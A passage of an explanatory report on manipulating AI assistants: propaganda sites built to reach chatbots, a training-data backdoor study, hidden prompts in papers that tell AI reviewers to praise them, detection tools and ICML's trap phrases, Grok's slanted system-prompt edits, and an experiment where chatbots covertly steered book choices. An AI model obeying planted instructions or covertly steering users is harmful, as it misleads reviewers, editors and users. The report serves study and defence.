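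DFRLab writes that propaganda has already compromised training data, citing evidence from RT and Chinese press releases. It could not test Pravda because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. Completing a propaganda article also doesn't show that a model would affirm its claims, since the same model might correctly answer "no" when asked whether the laboratories exist.

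Both DFRLab and the American news site Drop Site support their warnings with the October 2025 study of 250 planted documents by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab's summary says that so few documents can "compromise the answers" of a large model, which sounds much broader than what the experiment tested. In the main experiment, the planted documents paired an unusual trigger phrase with random text. The trained models produced gibberish when the phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The rest of the training data gave the phrase no other meaning, so it didn't counteract the planted documents. This may be why about the same number of planted documents was needed regardless of the amount of clean text in the training data.

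To get a model to answer a plain question with the claim that Zelensky banned Truth Social, planted articles would have to compete with the rest of its training data about him and with later training that rewards accurate answers. The study did not test this. It shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling any fixed percentage of the training data, which is a serious security problem. Planting a false claim could take far more than 250 documents if it concerns a well-covered war, but might take fewer if it concerns a village that nobody else has written about.

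### A contract that mentions GPT

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, runs Clock Tower X. The firm works for Israel through the advertising group Havas. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 allows such work but requires people who try to influence American policy or opinion for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their agreements.

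Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Parscale registered on 18 September 2025 for a $6 million contract running until the end of that year. Responsible Statecraft reported that the firm promised to aim at least 80% of its content at young people, reach 50 million impressions a month, and use search optimization software from Market Brew. The firm also promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed this aim to the Washington Examiner, in *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

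A filing in December 2025 raised the sum to $9 million, according to Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, and the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a total of $46.5 million. The June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) covers $31.5 million of this, in seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, each for "Digital Advertising". It names Havas as the client and describes the work as media services for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The filing doesn't mention AI, and the Justice Department received it more than two months after the first payment period began.

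Still, far more is known about the firm's work than about Pravda because the firm registered. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 38 batches of the firm's material between late May and early August 2026, along with forms naming individual staff. A February filing by Clock Tower X (2026) includes a page from Allyvia, one of the firm's websites, with the required statement that the firm is distributing the material on behalf of the State of Israel. When the Washington Examiner described 11 such sites, Parscale replied, with some justification, that it hadn't uncovered anything because the filings were public.

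The filings do not cover how the sites are designed or whether they work. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that Parscale's team built an imitation AI platform and tested which pages it picked up. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best. The team said popular assistants were using the sites, but it gave no data.

Outside tests produced mixed results. Axios tried one search on ChatGPT, and the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any either. Drop Site later asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as its top source, and Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. The tests used different assistants, questions and dates, and none shows how often assistants cite the sites. According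 to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), Drop Site also found that developers had trained many chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, on data from the sites. The article does not explain how Drop Site distinguished training from retrieval.

FARA requires Clock Tower X to label its pages, but it doesn't require AI assistants to repeat the label. Drop Site asked assistants for the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Copilot did not. Someone who asks an assistant may therefore not learn of the campaign, even though it is disclosed to the Justice Department and on the pages themselves.

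Registered firms also don't always mention chatbots in their filings. In August 2026 a site for a nonexistent think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, published more than 100 reports within about ten days, with titles that resemble questions to an assistant. A small note on the site names its creator, the advertising agency Piro, and its client, the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. In its filing, Piro mentions only educating the American public, according to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, but Responsible Statecraft found that Piro's own website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility". The evidence that this works is also mixed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* records tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site in reply to neutral questions, while Novara Media's *Israel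 Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* reports similar tests in which ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude did not.

### Sanctions, blocked sources and threat reports

The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, in 2025. Sanctions can make it harder for the company to do business in Europe, but they don't remove its pages from the web or from an assistant's search results. DFRLab found that workarounds and weak rules let sanctioned organisations continue much as before. The Demos test suggests that models may not detect that a source is under sanctions.

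Providers can block a source themselves, at least in retrieval. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. Even the direct quoting seems not to have stopped completely, because Alyukov and colleagues got their 28 Copilot answers with Pravda links on 22 April. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding domains and that its stories remain available from the outlets it copies. Blocking a list of addresses is easy and worth doing, but someone has to keep the list up to date. For training data, DFRLab recommends checking archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out propaganda before training.

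Some providers also publish reports on the propagandists they catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the institute used the names of real researchers.

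OpenAI does not say that this campaign tried to influence chatbots. It came to light because the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts. A network that only publishes web pages for assistants to find doesn't need an account with the provider, so it leaves no usage records. The provider would have to look for it among the sources its assistant retrieves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* recommends that AI companies routinely publish threat reports, as social media companies do. Such reports would be more useful against these networks if they included sources that providers had blocked or demoted.

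### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Anyone who blocks sources must decide which ones to block. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100 for trustworthiness, but it is a private company that has itself faced criticism, as heise online's *Poisoning training data* notes. Governments have more legitimacy to impose sanctions, but they also have more reason to abuse a list of banned sources. The China Media Project's worry about a state whitelist applies to blacklists too. Alyukov and colleagues warn that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable media and increase support for repressive policies.

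Keeping every source and presenting several perspectives isn't neutral either, because it can make an invented claim look respectable. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nilsson-Julien that Claude is meant to offer a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source has an agenda. That works well when the disagreement is real. But in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without endorsing its claim presented its stories among "conflicting reports".

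State funding alone would be a poor reason to block a source, since it would also exclude public broadcasters. Publishing falsehoods is a better reason, but it is hard to apply to a whole site. Parscale says his sites correct false claims about Israel, and one Hanover report contradicts a theory about foreign money in American universities that Israel's prime minister has promoted. Judging such sites on accuracy would mean checking hundreds of articles about a bitterly disputed war.

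Providers need less political discretion to judge a campaign's conduct than to judge its content. Copying articles under false names, inventing a think tank and running 182 addresses as if they were separate publications are deceptive whatever the articles say. For registered campaigns, providers can take an even simpler step and show users the label that American law already requires on the page.

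## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers

Some researchers have put hidden messages to AI assistants in papers they wanted to publish. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before accepting it, and some reviewers give the file to an assistant and ask for an assessment. An author who expects this can hide a request for praise in the file, where the assistant will read it but a person won't see it.

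Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported in July 2025 that 17 preprints, papers posted online before review, contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. All were on arXiv, the largest preprint site, and most concerned computer science. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. The authors hid the instructions by making the text white or extremely small.

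*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. Ten asked for a positive review, three told the assistant to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three outlined the whole review, with four strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* reports that Nature also found 18 papers, from 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei counted only the lead authors' institutions, which probably explains most of the difference between its count and Nature's.

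The true number is probably higher, because conference submissions are usually confidential and authors can delete the text before they post a paper publicly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with an instruction written inside a figure in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The journal version doesn't contain the instruction.

### The "lazy reviewers" defence

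A KAIST professor who had co-written one of the 17 papers called the hidden text inappropriate and said the authors would withdraw it from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the text affects only people who break the rules. Another author, whose paper a conference had rejected over a hidden prompt, made a similar argument in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), comparing the prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

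The complaint about reviewers is justified, as ICML later found, but the comparison fails because hot sauce hurts the thief and gives him away. A reviewer whose assistant obeys a request for praise gets a favourable review to hand in, and the author gets a better chance of publication. Nothing in the review shows that the trap worked, and an author who suspected it had would have good reason to keep quiet. Lin points out that a real trap would expose the use of AI without helping the author, for example by telling the assistant to review a different paper. All 18 papers contained instructions that would help their authors if followed.

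The defence also does not account for authors who hid nothing and are competing for the same places. Some publishers, such as Springer Nature, allow AI in parts of the review process, so the hidden text can mislead a reviewer who has broken no rule.

That doesn't prove that every author set out to cheat. Many of the prompts are nearly identical, which suggests to Lin that authors copied them from one another. Lin therefore calls the prompts a "questionable research practice", a category that covers lesser misconduct than fabricating data and doesn't specify a motive. This seems reasonable for the one-line prompts, but it is hard to see how anyone could naively include an outline for a glowing review of their own paper.

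### Comparing the file with the page

A PDF stores the characters on a page along with instructions for drawing them, so the text that software extracts can differ from what a person sees. Google's spam rule on hidden text deals with the same difference on websites. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a program that looks for it in documents:

1. The program extracts the text and picks out passages that look like instructions to an AI model.
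2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear.
3. It uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of words into text, to read that image.
4. If the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the image, it reports a hidden prompt.

The text that software extracts from a PDF often differs from the visible text for innocent reasons. Many academic PDFs contain fonts that look fine on the page but that software cannot reliably convert back into characters. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) checked 30 random high-confidence warnings about fonts, and all 30 were false alarms. The paper's tool rarely reported hidden instructions in ordinary papers, so an editor could sensibly investigate those reports before the font warnings.

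Comparing OCR output with extracted text can also reveal a more sophisticated trick that uses an altered font. In an experiment reported in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) altered a font so that a reader might see "copyright information" while software extracted an instruction to praise the paper. OCR would read the harmless words, which would not match the extracted text.

Instructions that appear only inside an image are harder to detect. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) explains that an assistant that looks at images of the pages might read faint lettering in a graph, while a detector that inspects only the embedded text can miss it. PhantomLint has the same weakness because it starts from extracted text. A detector that used only OCR, however, could miss text hidden in the file. The instruction that Retraction Watch describes was a text box, so Nick Brown, who investigates problems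 in published research, was able to find it by searching the PDF for the word "ignore".

The comparison also does not detect visible instructions or ordinary text written to get a better rating from an AI reviewer. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, tested abstracts rewritten without changing the science. On a ten-point scale, the strongest method raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Rewriting took about five minutes and cost $1 per paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment that repeatedly revised papers in response to AI reviews without changing the evidence. Scores from three models rose by an average of 1.21 points. Checks for hidden text cannot find such changes, which look much like normal editing.

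### How much hidden text changes an AI review

Experiments differ on how much hidden prompts change AI reviews, partly because AI reviewers are generous even without them. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the real arXiv prompts on two papers that the model had rated 8.3 and 8 on average without it. The model also kept listing weaknesses, although the prompt told it not to. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used a range of models to produce 1,000 reviews of papers from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Simple hidden prompts pushed acceptance as high as 100%, but many models favoured acceptance more than 95% of the time even without them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), which covered 1,441 papers, found that a hidden prompt raised the average rating by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21.

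The effect was far larger in a medical experiment by Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*. They made four versions of a urology paper, three of which had deliberate flaws, and hid a sentence recommending acceptance. Three models reviewed the papers, with 30 runs for each condition. Under a neutral request for a review, average scores out of five changed as follows:

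| Model | Without hidden text | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.14 | 4.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.00 | 4.99 |

Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The share of reviews that identified every flaw, the study's strict measure of detection, fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. This may be worse than the inflated scores, because an editor can discount a score but may never learn of a flaw the review omits. However, all the versions came from one paper, so the 30 runs measure only how consistently the models treated it. The three models are also small and now old.

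The effect of hidden instructions varies with the model. In *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), they turned rejections into acceptances much more often with open models than with closed ones, which mostly kept their original decision or stayed close to it. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another AI conference. To exclude scores that were already high, they looked at papers a model had rated below 8 without the hidden instruction. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of these to 8 or above, though the fraction depended heavily on the model family.

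It is less clear whether asking the assistant for a critical review protects against hidden prompts. In Lin's informal test, hidden prompts made no difference when the assistant had been told to write a negative review. But when Choi and colleagues asked for strict criticism, two of their three models still recommended acceptance every time, and the third recommended only minor revisions. Both results could be right, because only the request for a negative review tells the assistant what to conclude.

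These experiments measure what an AI model writes, but the decision to publish a paper also involves the person who submits the review, the other reviewers and an editor. Nobody knows how many papers, if any, were published because of hidden text.

### Rules, rejections and a retraction

On 11 July 2025, within days of Nikkei's report, ICML answered the "lazy reviewers" defence by adding a statement to its *Publication Ethics*. Under the statement, submitting a paper with a hidden prompt intended to get a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use AI. Similarly, an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though reviewers are not allowed to take one.

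ICML had already accepted a handful of papers with hidden prompts. It did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but it reported them to its oversight committee and board. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, violations can lead to rejection, and ICML may give violators' names to other conferences and journals that ask. ICLR's 2026 policy also treats hidden instructions as misconduct, according to Li and colleagues.

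In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted a paper by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China, who confirmed that they had added a hidden prompt when they revised it, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*. The paper had been published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* with the prompt in its data availability statement. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn. Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers and publishers that leave final copyediting to machines.

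### ICML's own hidden marks

In 2026 ICML itself used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned AI, while Policy B allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Only reviewers who had chosen Policy A, or had said they would accept either policy, had to follow the ban.

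The organisers picked two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI model to include both in its review. If both appeared in a review, the reviewer had probably given the file to an assistant and copied its answer. Unlike the authors' prompts, the hidden instruction contained no request for a better or worse verdict.

The method comes from Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on assumptions about how people write. A general AI-text detector may flag someone with a bland style, but a bland reviewer is no more likely than anyone else to guess two random phrases. Suppose an honest review happened to contain ten phrases from the list. The chance that they included both of the phrases picked for that paper would be:

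(10 ÷ 170,000) × (9 ÷ 169,999) ≈ 1 in 320 million

Because a conference has many thousands of reviews, ICML also calculated the probability of wrongly flagging even one of the reviews under Policy A. This probability, called the family-wise error rate, was one in 10,000. The calculation covers coincidences, but not reviewers who notice the instruction and quote it as a warning, so a person checked every flagged review.

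ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions. The papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other people's papers as part of submitting their own. ICML also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people from its reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. Its announcement originally linked the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers, which the organisers corrected on 26 March.

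The flagged reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the share under Policy A must have been higher. The method also misses many cases. Models didn't always follow the instruction, though most did more than 80% of the time in tests before the submission deadline. Reviewers could also remove the instruction or rewrite the assistant's answer, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

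One objection is that when ICML rejected a paper because of one author's review, co-authors who had followed every rule lost their place too. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, calls the exercise absurd because an overloaded system pushes reviewers towards AI, and next year they will check for the marks. Careful reviewers probably will, but ICML caught hundreds of careless ones even though the method was known.

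NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its 2026 submissions, and at least one reviewer blamed a paper's authors for them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converts some PDFs to Word, which made the text visible. He told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He changed his mind after finding a prompt in a second paper. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice the text not to penalize the authors, but reviewers who never ask won't get that advice. Auer also objects that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

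### Why these cases could end in penalties

Conference organizers know who wrote each paper and review, and they keep the files, so they can compare a suspicious review with the exact PDF the reviewer received or ask an author to explain a hidden sentence. Microsoft's researchers also knew which companies the share buttons promoted, but they did not publish the names, and a company can change its website at any time.

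Authors and reviewers have also accepted the conference's rules in advance, so ICML can enforce them without proving that a hidden prompt changed a review or that anyone lost money. Some computer misuse and consumer protection laws would require that kind of proof. By contrast, a shop that publishes a false ranking of fitness trackers has usually made no agreement with the company whose assistant repeats it or with the people who read the answer.

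The rules still have to cover what the author did. The author who made the hot-sauce comparison had not explicitly violated the conference's policy, and learned that the prompt was a problem only when the rejection cited "scientific misconduct". Rewriting an abstract to get a better review from an AI is even harder to punish. The conference has the author's name and the file, but a rule against it would have to distinguish an abstract written for an AI reviewer from one that is just well written.

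## When the provider changes the answers: Grok's system prompt and the FTC's proposed statement

A provider writes its assistant's system prompt, so it can change the assistant's answers without white text or a share button. The best-known cases involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. Twice in the first half of 2025, someone at xAI edited Grok's prompt in a way that slanted its answers, and both times users noticed before the company gave an explanation.

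### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok can display its reasoning before it answers, and users who asked it to name the biggest spreader of misinformation saw the instruction there. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had made the change without asking.

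The second edit was much more conspicuous. Grok has an account on Musk's social network X and replies when someone tags it. On 14 May, it began answering dozens of posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else, Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. The phrase refers to a false claim that white South Africans are victims of a systematic extermination. The replies continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and anyone on X could see that they were out of place. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, users might have taken the answers for an ordinary error.

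xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt early that morning without authorization. It had blamed the February incident on an unauthorized change too, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The company did not name the person or explain exactly what they had changed. Grok told users that its prompt had ordered it to accept the claim as real, but a model can make up such an explanation. The word "unauthorized" also leaves a lot open. It means that someone skipped a procedure, and outsiders still don't know how senior that person was or what they wanted.

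Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists three promises xAI then made. xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, since whoever made the May edit had bypassed the existing review. It would also have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss.

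xAI soon published the prompts, which told Grok, among other things, to be "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The other two promises are harder to check because reviews and monitoring happen inside the company. Grok's later record is not reassuring. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), a joint comment by three American campaign groups, lists two more episodes from 2025. In July, after an update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and in November it heaped unrealistic praise on Musk.

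That doesn't prove xAI broke a promise, because reviewers can approve a bad change. According to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*, Musk has publicly admitted to intervening when Grok's answers upset him, and employee reviewers are unlikely to stop a change the owner wants. It is unclear whether xAI kept all three promises in 2026.

### What a published prompt can and cannot show

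GitHub keeps dated versions of each file, so anyone can see when a company added or removed a line. If the February instruction had appeared in a published prompt, a reader could have found it without asking Grok the right question. Researchers can also give the published prompt to the same model and compare its answers with the public assistant's. A large, lasting difference would suggest that something else is affecting the assistant.

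But the published file is only a copy, and outsiders have no direct way to confirm that it matches the text the live assistant reads. Someone who can get a change past the company's review can presumably also leave it out of the copy. The file may also omit instructions for particular products, or the rules that determine which web pages reach the model. Businesses that build assistants on a provider's model add their own prompts, like the one in the travel experiment that promoted the expensive flight to Mumbai.

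Changes made in training don't appear in the system prompt. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that developers cannot turn a raw model into a useful assistant without making choices, and Parikh found in tests that such training can shift which brands a model picks. A provider could train its model to favour one maker of fitness trackers and publish a prompt that doesn't mention it.

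The three groups still think a duty to publish prompts would be worthwhile, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some degree of openness. According to TechYes, few major AI companies published their prompts voluntarily in 2025, and xAI and Anthropic were among those that did. Publication would at least stop a provider from secretly steering answers through the system prompt, which is the easiest method.

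### A chatbot told to sell books

Grok's edits concerned politics, but a provider can also earn money by steering what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Princeton researchers Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well that works. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and let each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

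| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

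The detection score measures how many of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero. With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants noticed some steering, and they could usually tell which books it had favoured.

The instruction to persuade produced the effect with all five models. Conversation by itself made little difference, since the neutral chatbot did not significantly outperform the search page. The results therefore do not support the common explanation that users trust a conversation more than a list of links.

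The chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and it attached doubts and caveats to the unsponsored books. This lukewarm treatment was more closely associated with success than praise for the sponsored book was. Outright false claims were rare, so fact-checking the chatbot's answers would have turned up little wrong with them.

Telling the chatbot to hide its motive reduced its influence, but people still chose sponsored books at about twice the rate expected by chance, and only 14.6% noticed any steering. A provider that cared about its reputation might well accept less influence in return for a lower chance of being noticed.

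The experiment doesn't show how much harm such steering does. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, whereas a traveller who takes the sponsored flight to Mumbai pays hundreds of dollars extra. Participants also spent none of their own money and chose only once. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book, people in all five groups kept the book at similar rates, between 30% and 39%. After learning about the sponsorship, a net of about 5% of participants in the three persuasion groups gave up the book, while the change in the search group was negligible.

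### What a label does

People given warnings and labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. With about 400 people in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of roughly 12 points to a very small rise, so it doesn't show that labels have no effect. The two groups also took part in different weeks, which makes the comparison a little less reliable. More than half of the people who received a warning still chose a sponsored book.

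ChatGPT's labelled ads appear below the response, and in principle the answer itself stays the same. In the experiment, by contrast, the labels marked books that the chatbot was arguing for. The result is therefore good evidence that a label is weak protection when the assistant itself promotes the sponsor's product, but it is poor evidence against labels on separate ads. Salvi and colleagues suggest keeping recommendations separate from commercial aims, having independent auditors examine system prompts, and restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use.

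### The FTC's argument

The Federal Trade Commission wants to treat some hidden steering by providers as deception. Its draft, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in July 2026 after President Trump had ordered the agency to prepare one. PPC Land (2026) summarizes the nine pages. The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies advertise their assistants as aiming for the best answer that the technology allows. The FTC quotes Anthropic's promise that Claude is "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
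2. Consumers believe this. The FTC cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check the answers they get.
3. A company that deliberately trains or configures its assistant to put an undisclosed objective ahead of accuracy therefore misleads them about something that matters.
4. The company can avoid this by disclosing the objective clearly and persistently. A line in the terms of service is not enough.

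The draft does not cover hallucinations, which are errors that result from the limits of the technology. According to the news site SAN, it also does not cover refusals to produce illegal material such as child pornography, or limits meant to prevent cyberattacks. Under the draft, the company's motive is irrelevant. In the FTC's main example, a developer trains a model to correct what it considers "historical injustices" in the facts and doesn't tell users.

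Tech Policy Press points out that, on this theory, a company may give its chatbot any political slant it likes, provided it doesn't promise otherwise. But the FTC reads general claims about accuracy as an implied promise that there is no slant, so a company could make that promise without mentioning politics.

The draft also objects to state laws, especially a Colorado law on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, which takes effect in January 2027. The FTC (2026) says the Colorado law appears to force companies to alter their models' output for ideological reasons, and that federal law implicitly overrides it where the two conflict.

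This is hard to accept even for someone who likes the rest of the draft. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that a company can obey both laws by following Colorado's rules and telling its customers that it does. The three campaign groups add that Colorado mainly requires documentation and notices to consumers, and that a policy statement doesn't have the force of law. They cite a 2010 ruling in which a federal appeals court threw out an order against the cable company Comcast because the communications regulator had relied on its own policy statement without a sufficient basis in statute.

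Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the draft, and the comment period ended on 31 July. In early September, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had set no date for a final version, and none is known to have appeared since. Even a final statement would create no new duties, and the FTC would still have to prove each case under its general ban on deceptive practices.

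### Who decides what is accurate

The FTC received more than 300 comments, and CyberScoop found that most were critical. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, wants the agency to adopt the draft "in full". The group argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to present progressive values as neutral, and that a reasonable customer would not expect this from their advertising.

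There is some evidence of a political lean. SAN mentions a Washington Post investigation in which most leading chatbots skewed left, ChatGPT most of all. But a lean doesn't show that anyone intended it, just as a model's preference for Seiko doesn't show that Seiko paid. Sayyed notes that the FTC relies mainly on one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks for the claim that companies deliberately train models to distort facts. He suggests that the agency use its powers to find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens.

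Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation want the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that because human choices shape every model, an agency that judges a model's accuracy will end up judging its views, which the First Amendment forbids. They compare the draft to the government telling newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a prominent confession of bias. The draft's examples of bias are all left-wing ideas, but a later administration could use the same power against a model's statements about vaccines or the climate. Commenters at the Cato Institute, a right-leaning think tank that usually opposes regulation, also object to the government judging a model's accuracy.

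The groups also fear that the mere threat of an investigation will make companies adjust their models to suit the government. They note that the FTC took no action against xAI over any of the Grok incidents and that the Defense Department awarded xAI a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" episode. Anthropic, which Trump has called a "radical left" company, appears repeatedly in the draft's footnotes.

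The newspaper comparison goes a little too far, because the groups themselves accept that deception law may apply when a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another. The remaining dispute is about how much a company promises with a slogan. Sayyed would treat phrases like "truth-seeking AI companion" as boasts that nobody takes literally, unless the FTC has surveys showing that customers do.

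Grok's February prompt is a useful test of the proposed statement because the FTC could compare xAI's marketing of Grok as truth-seeking with an instruction to ignore sources that criticize its owner, without having to decide whether Musk spreads misinformation. The draft quotes Grok's slogan in a footnote but never mentions the edits to its prompt. xAI could reply that an unauthorized edit, quickly removed, is poor evidence of how it designed the product. That argument would be much weaker for changes that Musk asked for.

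### Paid recommendations

The FTC's reasoning fits secret paid recommendations better than it fits political bias. If a provider advertised its assistant as an impartial shopping guide but secretly took money from a tracker maker to recommend that company's products, investigators could prove the payment from company records. Nobody would have to decide which tracker is best, and shoppers care whether a recommendation is paid for.

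The wording also seems broad enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as undisclosed objectives "including ideological agendas", so ideology is only one kind. Sayyed argues that the principle must apply to all undisclosed steering or to none, unless there is evidence that consumers expect one kind and not another. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle to making a company disclose that it was paid than to making it say that it puts ideology before accuracy. The government has more freedom to require plain factual disclosures in commerce, and a company may sincerely dispute the statement about ideology.

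The FTC has not said it would use the statement this way, and its announcement refers only to ideological objectives. A second FTC draft applies similar reasoning to shops that secretly use a customer's personal data to set prices, but it doesn't extend to targeted advertising, according to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026). The agency may not need either statement to deal with hidden payments, since its endorsement guides already call for disclosing the connections behind a recommendation.

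Disclosure might satisfy the law without helping shoppers much. Salvi and colleagues warned participants in advance and labelled the sponsored books throughout, about as prominent and persistent a disclosure as the FTC could ask for. A provider that did the same could keep most of its influence and still have a good defence against a charge of deception.

### Outsiders who deceive the provider

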